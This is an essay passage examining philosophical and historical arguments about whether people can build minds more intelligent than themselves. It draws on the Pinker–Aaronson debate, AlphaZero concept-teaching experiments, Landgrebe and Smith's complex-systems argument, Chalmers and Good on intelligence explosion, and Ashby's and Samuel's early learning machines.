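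Psychologists find that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, and they call the shared component "general intelligence". In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the psychologist Steven Pinker accepts this finding but denies that it helps us understand how to build a greater mind. He compares general intelligence to an overall score for cars. Cars with better engines may also have better sound systems, but nobody learns how to build a "supervehicle" by extending the score upwards. He adds that if superintelligence meant very high test scores, it arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

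Pinker compares "superintelligence" to "superpower" in the comics. Anyone could define Superman's powers and recognise them on sight, but no single physiology produces flight, X-ray vision and cold breath. He thinks the idea of superintelligence likewise comes from imagination and not from an understanding of how things work.

Aaronson replied that Pinker had switched from one claim to another. By "coherent", Aaronson meant roughly that we could recognise the thing if we saw it. A perpetual motion machine passes that test although physics forbids it, so an idea can be coherent even if nothing could match it. Pinker answered that the test is too loose, because he could claim he would recognise a square circle by its four equal sides and constant distance from the centre. That is a fair criticism of the test, but a square circle contradicts itself, and nobody has found a contradiction in the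 idea of a mind that solves more problems than ours.

The disagreement then concerns whether such a mind could exist, and Aaronson gives reasons to think the human brain is not the limit. Human heads had to fit through the birth canal, brains had to run on little energy, and evolution did not select our ancestors for skill at algebraic number theory. He also imagines a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears that one future device will play music, carry messages, keep a calendar and do hard calculations, and who asks why anyone would expect one device to do such different things. The sceptic would be right that this is difficult, but computers now do all of it. Pinker's best point still holds, because imagining the device would not have told anyone how to make a transistor. But that point concerns a working conception of such a mind, and he has granted that people have the outline.

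### Free lunches

Kelly also argues that minds must make trade-offs, so a mind good at everything would be worse at each thing than a specialist. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel develops this idea more fully in *superintelligence is a free lunch*, which was first published in 2017 and appears on his site The Intrinsic Perspective. He draws on David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorems, which concern a method's average performance over all possible problems. They show that any method that does better than others on some problems does worse on average on the rest.

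Suppose a program sees two binary digits and has to guess the third. There are eight possible sequences of three digits, and if all are equally likely, every rule for guessing is right in four cases out of eight. A rule that guesses a repeat is right on 000 and wrong on 001. But if repetition is common in the sequences the program receives, the same rule will do very well. Legg and Hutter's weights favour simple patterns over irregular ones for a similar reason, so the theorems do not make all agents equal on their scale.

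Hoel knows that the theorems treat all problems alike, and he rests his case on a broader principle. He imagines an organism that is fitter in every environment than anything now living there. It would have to survive more heat than bacteria at deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. People can define such a creature, but evolution could not produce it, because adapting to one environment usually makes an organism less fit in another. Hoel thinks superintelligence is also definable but impossible.

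That comparison sets too high a standard, because a greater-than-human mind has to surpass people, not every specialised program at its own task. One reader commented on the essay that the theorems do not stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. The reader compared the theorems to the speed of light, which limits all machines but still allows very fast ones. Hoel does not show that human minds have reached the point where they can improve in one respect only by getting worse in another. He later added that single systems had come to do well at many tasks without the separate modules he had expected. He now expects machines with general abilities equal to ours in his lifetime, but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

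### Thoughts that people may be unable to have

Someone could accept all this and still suspect that people can never understand what makes a greater mind greater. In 1989, the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and McGinn saw no reason to think that human minds can grasp everything. His main example was the link between the brain and consciousness. Introspection shows people their consciousness but not their brains, and observing a brain shows tissue and electrical activity but not consciousness, so he thought neither could give people the concept that links the two.

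If intelligence depends on some property that human minds cannot grasp, people might never have a working conception of a greater mind. They could still refer to the property by its effects, as McGinn does with whatever explains consciousness. But consciousness is a difficult case for the argument from the missing example, because people have billions of conscious brains to study. If McGinn is right, the difficulty is a limit on human thought, and having an example would not remove it.

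David Wolpert, known for the no-free-lunch theorems, has argued for a mathematical limit on what any physical intellect can know. Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* described this limit alongside Gödel's and Turing's results. In later work, Wolpert (2022) asks what people can discern about things they cannot even conceive of. He thinks that human language is severely limited, and that mathematics may be too, since people ultimately formulate it in language. In an excerpt on the Santa Fe Institute's website, he suspects that his dog cannot imagine that its food can is made of processed rock, or that machines draw the white lines in the sky. People may likewise be unable to imagine other truths.

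The example works because we know what the dog is missing. We cannot give an example of our own blind spots, so it is hard to say how many we have or whether they include the workings of a greater mind. Vinge also used a dog, to argue that speed is not enough. He doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. He distinguished a sped-up mind like ours from a "strongly" superhuman one, which corresponds roughly to Bostrom's quality form. Wolpert suggests that people might still get past their limits by meeting an alien intelligence, or by building a hyper-computer to investigate what its creators cannot comprehend. The second suggestion assumes that people can make something whose discoveries are beyond them.

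The physicist David Deutsch rejects the comparison with dogs. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. He compares this to computers, which past a certain threshold can all run the same programs, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks human minds have crossed a similar threshold for explanation and dogs have not. In his view, a machine could be faster than we are or remember more, but people could use computers to make up the difference, and no mind could have thoughts that we could never understand. Deutsch also holds that knowledge starts with guesses, which people then criticise and test, so he would see no need for an example to copy.

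The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the step from computers to understanding. Someone could carry out a greater mind's calculations with pencil and paper and have no idea what they were about. Deutsch would answer that people can also look for an explanation of what they are doing, but he needs a reason to think they would always find one. Kelly points out a practical difficulty in his 2017 essay, which is that universal computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited time and memory, and no real computer or brain does. An idea that would take a person ten thousand years to understand is within human reach in Deutsch's sense, but no one lives long enough to understand it. So even if Deutsch is right, a machine could be greater than we are in every way that matters in practice.

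### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess allows a limited test of whether people can grasp what a stronger mind knows. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts represented inside the program, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

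The researchers compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered, and searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the two. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept and kept it only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero choose the right moves in new positions. The rule for choosing that weaker version removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1 per cent of the rest because they were not clearly more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

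Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
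| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opposing king's position, then retreated the bishop to the same square. The weakness made it possible to give up the queen later for a lasting advantage.

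*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), called AlphaZero's additional knowledge "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The 2025 version is more careful and presents the teaching as a proof of concept. Four grandmasters are too few for firm conclusions, and the later puzzles may have been easier for some of them. Studying AlphaZero's answers may also have taught the players to look for strange moves in general. The experiment had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without those answers, so it cannot separate this effect from learning the concepts.

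The filtering also limits the result because it selected only concepts that another player could learn from examples. The scores therefore don't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could not learn. The researchers asked the grandmasters to describe their thinking at each stage, but the scores count only correct moves, and a player can find the right move without being able to explain it. Schut and colleagues found it hard to say what the puzzles for a single concept had in common. Still, the improvement is some evidence against the view that weaker players cannot learn a stronger player's ideas. It is not evidence against the exemplar premise, because the grandmasters had a real, stronger player to learn from.

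## Must makers understand a mind before they can make it?

If defenders of the argument from the missing example grant that people have an outline conception of a greater mind, they must hold that makers need a working conception, one detailed enough to build from. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, make the fullest modern case for a premise of this kind in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025). They argue that nobody can build a machine whose intelligence equals or exceeds ours, because this would require a mathematical model that nobody can have.

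### The argument from complex systems

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, William Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist and colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, divides the first edition's argument into steps that can be summarized as follows.

1. Artificial intelligence is the application of mathematics to modelling the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
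3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, and this requires a mathematical model that predicts how the brain behaves.
4. Nobody can model a complex system in that way.
5. So nobody can engineer a machine as intelligent as a human, let alone a more intelligent one.

"Complex" is a technical term here. The weather and the stock market are complex systems, but a nuclear reactor in normal operation is not, because engineers can predict what it will do. In his *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists seven features that Landgrebe and Smith attribute to complex systems.

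- They change over time, gaining and losing elements and even kinds of element.
- Their elements have different functions and so interact in different ways.
- All four basic physical forces typically act in them together.
- Averaging over their possible states does not reveal which path they will take.
- A reliable supply of energy keeps them from settling into equilibrium.
- The boundary between them and their surroundings keeps shifting.
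- They are chaotic, so small differences at the start may lead to large ones later.

Landgrebe and Smith believe that the brain has all of these features and that no existing mathematics can handle them. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. He adds that they do not expect one soon.

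If this argument works, it supports the conception premise but not the claim that people fail because they lack an example. People already have billions of human brains to study, yet Landgrebe and Smith think people still cannot build a machine that even equals the human mind. A greater mind left behind by aliens would presumably be a complex system too, so having one to take apart would not help.

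### Copying a brain and doing what it does

Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith prove much less than they claim. They say they mean strict mathematical impossibility, and their example is the halting problem. Mathematicians have proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. But Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof about complex systems. They show at most that no known mathematics is adequate. To support the claim that none ever will be, they appeal to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, although they also expect mathematicians to discover new types of model. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

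Rapaport also rejects the claim that engineers have to emulate the brain. In his terms, one system *simulates* another if it produces the same results by any means, and *emulates* it if it produces them in the same way, perhaps down to the same internal steps. A pocket calculator simulates a schoolchild doing long multiplication but does not emulate the child. Most AI researchers want only simulation, he says, and the simulation need not match any particular person. Human abilities cover a range, and a machine has human-level intelligence if its abilities fall within that range.

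A model can also leave out a great deal and still be good enough. Rapaport borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, who points out that a hot-air balloonist has no use for a description of every atom of gas in the balloon. People also manage with incomplete pictures of the world. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but Rapaport would ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. He compares their argument to the claim that people cannot reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

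Landgrebe and Smith have since denied that their argument depends on perfection. They say people cannot model, at any level of exactness, how even a foraging parrot deals with a new situation. That may be true, but it does not answer Rapaport's objection that a machine might do what a brain does without anyone having a model of the brain.

Simon also points out that scientists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do, even though nobody can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land. Similarly, someone who wants to build an intelligent machine needs only a new system with human-level intelligence, which need not be as complex as a human, although someone who hopes to survive death as a computer program may need an exact copy of their own brain. Simon admits that nobody has yet shown that engineers can build even a new system of this general type.

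Landgrebe and Smith make two concessions that weaken the demand for a mathematical model. They accept that people can create intelligence without mathematics by having children. They also accept that engineers sometimes rely on tests where they have no mathematical model, such as for the tyre friction that slows a car or an aeroplane. They could answer that parents only start a process that already exists, and that tyres are one part of a machine whose other parts engineers understand. But once they accept that tests can replace a model for some parts, they need to explain why tests could never replace one for an intelligent machine.

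### Minds that nobody designed

Human minds are the best evidence against the premise that someone must conceive of a mind before it can be made. On the standard account of evolution, nobody conceived of a human mind before one existed, and there was no earlier one to copy. Animals varied, their offspring inherited some of the differences, and those whose brains helped them survive and reproduce left more descendants.

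In 1868 Robert Beverley MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin, complained that Darwin's theory made "Absolute Ignorance" the artificer, in place of absolute wisdom. Its fundamental principle, he wrote, was that one can make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. He thought that stating this principle was enough to refute it. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that MacKenzie had described Darwin's idea accurately and that the idea was correct. Dennett called it "competence without comprehension" and thought Alan Turing had found the same thing in arithmetic, since a computer can add numbers without knowing what addition is.

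MacKenzie's complaint depends on a general form of the conception premise, that nothing intricate comes about unless someone first knows how to make it. A defender can reply that the premise applies only to makers, and that evolution is not a maker because it has no intentions. This reply keeps the premise's wording but gives up the main reason for believing it. If minds can arise where nobody understands anything, the defender has to explain why people, unlike evolution, must understand a mind before making one.

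In his 2010 paper, Chalmers uses evolution to argue that people can build human-level machines. His first premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically, without a miracle. His second is that if evolution could do this, people can too, and probably within centuries, because they can add foresight to a process that had none. He concludes that people will produce human-level AI unless something prevents them from using their abilities.

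Evolution's success in producing minds may not show that people can do the same. Life took about four billion years to arrive at human minds, in immense populations, and each organism lived or died in a real environment that nobody had to simulate. Chalmers notes that an opponent might say evolution needed a history too complex for people to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. Our own existence is poor evidence of how much luck was needed, because even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would find that it had evolved on theirs.

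People have some advantages over natural selection. They can select for intelligence directly, whereas natural selection favoured it only when it helped animals leave descendants. They don't have to wait twenty years for each generation, and they can take a good part from one design and put it into another. Nobody knows whether these advantages make up for having less time and working on a smaller scale. Evolution shows that a mind can arise without anyone conceiving of it first, but it doesn't show how long people would need to produce one by a similar route.

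Landgrebe and Smith deny that people can take this route. In their view, a machine has a fixed set of possible states because engineers build it from a model, whereas an evolving system's possible states change. Simon sees no clear reason why digital systems must lack the features of complex ones. His examples include neural networks, programs whose many internal settings change during training. They often get stuck short of the best solution, and their behaviour can be chaotic or nearly so. He adds that even if nothing digital is complex in this sense, neural organoids certainly are, and people assemble them from living nerve cells and can program them.

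### Steam engines, aeroplanes and ether

Inventors have often made things work before anyone could explain them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine pumped water out of a mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines in 1824, and physicists worked out the main laws of heat and work around the middle of that century. Newcomen learned from earlier human devices, but he had no steam engine in nature to copy. Rapaport observes that Landgrebe and Smith themselves mention steam engines as systems that people cannot fully analyse mathematically, and that people have built them anyway.

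Newcomen built his steam engine without a theory of heat, which counts against the demand for a complete mathematical model. It does not count against the conception premise, because he knew what the boiler, the piston and each valve were for and could have told another craftsman how to make them. Builders of a mind might likewise do without a full theory of intelligence and still need to know what each part of their machine does.

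Flight is a different case because nature provided an example. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in 1977 that people need not understand everything about themselves to build a machine that thinks better than they do. "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly," he added, in a remark quoted by Rapaport. Aeroplanes have no feathers and do not flap, yet many fly faster than any bird, so their makers surpassed the natural example without fully explaining it.

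The inventors of the aeroplane had birds as an example, so flight cannot show that people could manage without one. The Wright brothers also learned about lift and control from gliders and a wind tunnel before they built a powered aeroplane. Fredkin's comparison with flight gives us reason to think that engineers can ignore much of how the brain works, but they would still have to find out which parts. Before the Wrights, many inventors wrongly supposed that flapping was essential.

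Anaesthesia is a more relevant example because it acts on minds. William Morton, a Boston dentist, publicly demonstrated the use of ether in surgery in 1846. Doctors learned by trial to produce the effect reliably, even though scientists still don't agree on exactly how anaesthetics remove consciousness. People can therefore predict and control something important about the brain without a model of the cells involved. But doctors who use ether only interrupt a mind that already exists, which is much easier than making one.

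### What Deep Blue's programmers knew

None of these cases involved people making something intelligent. Yudkowsky chose one that did in his post *Building Something Smarter* (2 November 2008), which readers discussed again in *[SEQ RERUN] Building Something Smarter*. He was arguing against a popular picture of an intelligent machine as a tape recorder that plays back what its programmers put in. If that picture were accurate, no machine could know more than its programmers.

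Yudkowsky argues that someone programming a chess computer on the tape-recorder model would have to choose a good move for every position that might come up, which would take far longer than a lifetime. Even if the programmer finished, the machine would play no better than the programmer. Deep Blue's team instead wrote a search for winning moves. They knew the rules of chess and what counts as winning, and their machine beat Kasparov even though they played much worse than he did. Yudkowsky thinks it is useless to call this paradoxical, "since it actually happened".

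Deep Blue's programmers understood how its search worked but did not know which moves it would find. The conception premise is plausible if it means that makers must understand the method they use, but false if it means that they must already understand everything the finished machine will work out. Someone who hears that people "cannot build what they do not understand" may agree with the first meaning and then draw a conclusion that depends on the second.

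Yudkowsky thinks engineers need understanding and cannot rely on tests alone. If they test four promising designs and keep the best, he says, the test contributes at most two bits of information, since two yes-or-no answers can pick out one of four. The engineers' own thought must have supplied the rest, by finding four designs worth testing among the countless useless ones. He counts Deep Blue as a product of this kind of thought.

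A reader of the post replied that a designer's thinking depends on earlier tests. A car designer relies on other people's measurements of metal strength and air resistance. Our ancestors had the same kind of brain but could not have designed a car, because nobody had made those measurements yet. Repeated testing also changes Yudkowsky's calculation. If engineers run a thousand rounds, each with four variations on the previous winner, the tests can contribute up to 2,000 bits. The variations need not come from careful thought, and the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby proposed a random source of moves for a chess machine. How much the makers must understand therefore depends on how many rounds of testing they can run.

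Another reader asked what process would produce something smarter than its makers in general, not only at chess. Yudkowsky's post does not describe one. Deep Blue's programmers could define winning exactly, so the machine could detect when a line of play ended in checkmate, but nobody has an equally exact definition of success in history or government. Deep Blue shows that makers do not always have to be able to do what their machine does. Anyone who wants a machine that surpasses its makers in every field still has to find a method and a way to judge the results.

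A defender of the conception premise might say that a search or training method is an idea detailed enough to build from, and so counts as a working conception. The premise is then hard to deny, but it no longer helps the argument, because the exemplar premise becomes implausible. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, did not need a player stronger than Kasparov to get the idea of searching through moves.

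### Methods that can go further

Chalmers gives a reason to think that people who build a machine as intelligent as themselves will go on to build a more intelligent one, even though they have no greater mind to copy. His argument concerns the method by which they reach human-level AI. He calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it so that it yields more intelligent systems.

1. If there is human-level AI, people will have produced it by an extendible method.
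2. If they produced it by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend the method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
4. So if there is human-level AI, greater-than-human AI will soon follow, unless something prevents it.

Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades. Things that might prevent it include disasters, a lack of desire to go further, and deliberate efforts to stop the work. He says the claims about extending the method follow from his definition, so the argument depends on whether people will reach the human level by an extendible method.

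Makers may not need to understand a mind before they can make it. Biological reproduction is the usual way of making human-level minds, but Chalmers remarks that better sex would not make our babies geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because beyond a certain point, improving the emulation would only produce a more accurate copy of the same mind. An exemplar is most useful to people who want to copy it, but copying may only give them a mind as capable as the exemplar.

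Emulation could still help people go further, since they could run the copies on faster hardware or in large groups, modify them, or use them to learn how thinking works. But Chalmers says emulation would then need another method to supplement it. He thinks direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are all likely to be extendible. People can improve almost any program, and they can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. None of this requires a more intelligent machine to copy.

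The definition makes the argument look stronger than it is. Researchers might improve a method many times on the way to human-level intelligence and then find that further work adds nothing. Despite the earlier improvements, the method would not be extendible in Chalmers's sense, because that depends on whether it can be improved further. Chalmers considers whether progress could stop there because human intelligence is at or near a peak, with no easy path to anything higher, or because people's ability to create intelligence runs out at exactly the human level. He finds neither very plausible but does not claim to rule them out.

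Most methods of building a mind have no special connection with human beings, so it would be a strange coincidence if every method stopped at the human level. Emulation is an exception because engineers copy a human brain, and imitation of human work may be another. The objection that machines must stop at our level is therefore stronger against methods that copy people than against methods that reward a machine for solving problems.

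### Good's later machines

Good's stepwise argument reduces how much people have to understand, because they need a working conception of only the first ultraintelligent machine. Chalmers works out what each step requires, and his notation also makes the creator-limit principle precise.

For programming, the creator-limit principle is that no system can create a better programmer than itself. Good's sequence can start with us only if people can create a better programmer than themselves. To continue at the same rate, it also needs what Chalmers calls a *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

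How far the machines surpass the original human makers depends heavily on proportionality. If each machine is 10 per cent better than its maker, the forty-ninth is more than 100 times as good as the original makers. Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, where a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. If the gains keep halving, no machine will be more than about 21 per cent better than the original makers. Every machine is better than its own maker in both cases, but only the first case leads to anything like an intelligence explosion.

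Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he expects small gains in design ability to have large effects. His example is that Turing's advantage over an average person was enough for him to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. That is one striking case, and Turing built on other people's work. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, also thinks the key issue is how much a machine gains by using its intelligence to make further improvements. The mathematician Samuel Alexander has proved a theorem that counts against the stepwise argument for one idealised kind of machine.

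Good's reasoning starts from a machine that surpasses every human designer. People would have to build that machine or something that leads to it, and his reasoning does not explain how they could. An objector can accept that an ultraintelligent machine would design a better one and still deny that people could start the sequence.

Chalmers mentions that the sequence could begin well below the human level. A machine much less intelligent than people would be enough if it could improve itself or design a slightly better successor, and if each successor could do the same. People would then need a working conception of only the first machine. Chalmers does not think such machines are obviously possible, but he allows that evolution may be an indirect example. Some machine in the sequence would still have to produce a machine more intelligent than itself, but people would not have to take that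 step.

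## How a machine can play better than its designer

Deep Blue outplayed its programmers largely because it examined far more positions than they could. Few people find that mysterious, since machines have long done arithmetic faster than their makers. It is harder to see how a machine could develop better judgement than its designer, and so win even if both looked equally far ahead. Several pioneers of computing argued about this between 1843 and 1964, and by the end of that period one of them had lost to his own checkers program.

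### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She warned readers against exaggerating its powers, writing that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

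Lovelace's remark can mean two things, because people can know how to order a calculation without knowing its result. Her notes include a plan for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many parts of mathematics. Someone who followed the plan would be ordering the engine to produce numbers that perhaps nobody had yet worked out.

Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). If she meant that machines never do anything really new, he doubted that people could be sure they did either, since their original work may grow from what they were taught. If she meant that machines never surprise us, he replied that they often surprised him, usually because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. That reply is weak on its own, because even a kitchen scale can surprise someone who guessed the weight carelessly. His better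 point was that people wrongly assume that knowing a fact means immediately knowing everything that follows from it.

The assumption persisted after Turing's death. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (1964), the journalist Gilbert Burck described a computer's conclusions as the logical consequences of its data and program. People may not know what those consequences will be, even though the data and program determine them. The rules of checkers (draughts in Britain) determine that a game between two perfect players ends in a draw, but nobody knew this until Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved it by computer in 2007.

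Turing also suggested a way to make a machine without working out everything it would need to know. Engineers would write a fairly simple program, which he compared to a child's mind, and then educate it with rewards and punishments. He did not expect anyone to write a good child program the first time. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. This process would resemble evolution, but the experimenter's judgement would make it faster. Turing thought the teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the pupil. The makers' orders would then be about how to learn, so Lovelace's remark would not limit what the machine might end up knowing.

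### Ashby's chess player

Turing's teacher still has to judge the pupil's answers. Ashby, a psychiatrist and cyberneticist, found a case where this takes almost no skill. In a 1952 article he asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He ruled out machines that win by calculating further, so if the designer can see only three moves ahead, the machine can see only three too. Neither can follow most positions to the end of the game, so both have to judge which positions are promising. To outplay its designer, the machine must judge them better than the designer could have taught it to.

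Ashby's machine would acquire its judgement in four steps.

1. A random source supplies rules for choosing between positions.
2. The machine plays games using those rules.
3. It keeps the rules that win and discards the ones that lose.
4. It replaces the discarded rules with new random ones and plays again.

The designer has to know the rules of chess and be able to build a machine that detects checkmate, but does not have to know, for example, that a knight is usually weak at the edge of the board. If that is true, a machine that happens to try a rule against putting knights there will tend to win more games and so keep the rule.

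In *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, the editor connects the article with the argument from design, an argument for the existence of God that relies on the supposedly self-evident claim that a machine cannot show more design than its designer put into it. Ashby held that it can if it learns from experience, and the editor concludes that its true designer is the human designer together with the environment. A believer in the creator-limit principle could agree and count the environment among the makers. But the principle would then hardly limit what people can build, because they can let their machines learn from as much of the world as they like.

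Ashby presented his idea in March 1952 at one of the Macy conferences, where researchers from many fields met to discuss cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Two engineers, Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, objected that randomness adds no information and that a systematic search through the possible rules would work as well.

They were right that random numbers contain no information about chess. A machine that tried every rule in alphabetical order would eventually reach any rule that a random source might supply. Ashby later took a similar view in *What is an intelligent machine?* (1961), where he held that people and computers can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information. His chess machine gets that information from the results of its games.

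Ashby's answer still holds despite this objection. A machine that tries the rules in alphabetical order and keeps the ones that win will also end up with good rules its designer never knew. Bigelow and Wiesner had found a different way to generate candidate rules, but the improvement comes from testing them.

Systematic search can also work less well than random search in practice. Turing discussed this choice in 1950, using the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. You can start at 51 and work upwards, or you can pick numbers at random until you reach 81. If you pick at random, you may try the same number twice, but if you work upwards, you may have to get through a long stretch with no solutions. An alphabetical list of chess rules, for example, might well begin with a million versions of the same bad idea. Turing preferred the random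 method for learning machines because he expected many different solutions to be satisfactory.

### Amplifying selection

Ashby developed the idea in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), where he argued that intelligence is mostly a matter of selection. His example was the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1. It has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 signs, there are about 2⁷³ possible strings. Ashby calculated that if someone read the left and right turns of the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air as a code, the equation would appear more than 100,000 times a second. A child might scribble it too, but would scribble cos²x + sin²x = 2 just as readily. As the child learns mathematics, he writes fewer equations and a larger share of them are true.

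Ashby then considered a critic who says that a device can select only what its designer made it to select, and so "can do no more than he can". He compared this critic to a medieval engineer who knows levers and pulleys and concludes that no machine could amplify a man's power. The engineer is right that a man cannot get more work out of a lever than he puts in. But a man shovelling coal into a furnace can drive a whole factory, because his effort releases the much larger energy stored in the coal.

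Selection can also happen in two stages, with a small selection bringing about a much larger one. Suppose Ashby wants a plumber and knows of only two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green, which is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits. Similarly, a gardener picks a sieve, and the sieve then separates the stones from the soil.

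The secretary, however, needs a directory. Somebody had to collect those 50,000 numbers, just as the stoker's coal had to come from somewhere. A chess machine needs finished games instead, and it can play as many of those as it has time for.

Ashby had already built a device that worked on this principle. His Homeostat had four connected electrical boxes, each with a needle, and came to rest only when all four needles were stable at the centre. If a bystander changed the settings or the connections, the machine tried one random combination after another until the needles settled. Ashby had supplied about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers without working out which would restore the balance, so even this simple method found solutions he had not foreseen.

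Harder problems might take far too long to solve this way. Ashby imagined one with a thousand parts and a hundred options for each. Testing every combination at one a second would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. If the machine could settle each part separately, it would need only 100,000 tests, which would take a little over a day. Most real problems fall somewhere between these extremes. Ashby also pointed out that search is easier when a small change to a solution makes only a small difference to how well it works, because the machine can then improve the solution step by step.

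### Counting wins

A designer who can tell who has won a chess game, but not why, could still improve a chess program by counting wins. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the designer randomly changes how the program judges positions, then plays 400 games between the changed version and the current one, counting a draw as half a point. If the changed version scores at least 55 per cent, it replaces the current one.

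Two equally good versions would each score 50 per cent on average, with a standard error of at most √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400), or 2.5 percentage points. A score of 55 per cent is therefore about two standard errors above that average. A version no better than the current one would reach it by luck about once in 40 matches.

Chess ratings convert scores into points. If one player is rated *D* points above another, the formula is:

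expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A score of 55 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 35 rating points. If each step gains that much and the gains add up, the total grows as follows.

| Steps | Rating gain | Expected score against the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 55% |
| 2 | 70 | 60% |
| 5 | 174 | 73% |
| 10 | 349 | 88% |

If the original played exactly as well as its designer, the tenth version should score about 88 per cent against the designer. All the versions search the same number of moves ahead, so the gain comes from better judgement, as Ashby required. The designer has no stronger player to copy and doesn't need to know why the changes work.

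Luck makes the process slower than the table suggests. Suppose only one change in 100 is a real improvement of this size and the others make no difference. Out of 100 changes, two or three useless ones will pass the test by luck, and the good one will pass only about half the time. So the designer should test every change that passes in a second match of 400 games. About four in five of the changes that pass both matches will be real improvements, but finding each one will take around 150,000 games. Finding ten would take about 1.5 million games, which a machine playing one game a second could finish in two and a half weeks.

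Rating gains from one version to the next may also fail to add up. A new version might beat the previous one by exploiting a weakness that only the previous one has, and do no better against the original. The designer can check for this by playing the tenth version against the original, which again only requires counting wins. Eventually the designer may reach a version that no small change improves, even though a very different program would beat it.

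### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned in a similar way. Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program after only eight or ten hours of play. He gave the program the rules, a goal, and a list of features that might matter, such as how freely each side could move. He did not specify how important each feature was or whether it was an advantage.

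The program chose its moves by looking several moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions. Each score was a weighted sum of the position's features. To find good weights, Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during each game, while Beta kept its weights fixed.

The result of a game gives little information about which moves were good, so Samuel also needed a test that worked during play. After each move, Alpha compared its earlier score for the position with a new score calculated by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, and Alpha increased the weights of the features that had counted in its favour.

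Samuel recognised that this was nearly circular, because the program was using its own scores to correct its scores. It could work because looking ahead takes account of captures that the earlier score had only estimated. But he also saw that if a program scored every position by counting the squares on the board, its scores would always agree and it would learn nothing about checkers. He prevented this by including in every score a measure of which side had more pieces, and by not letting the program change that part.

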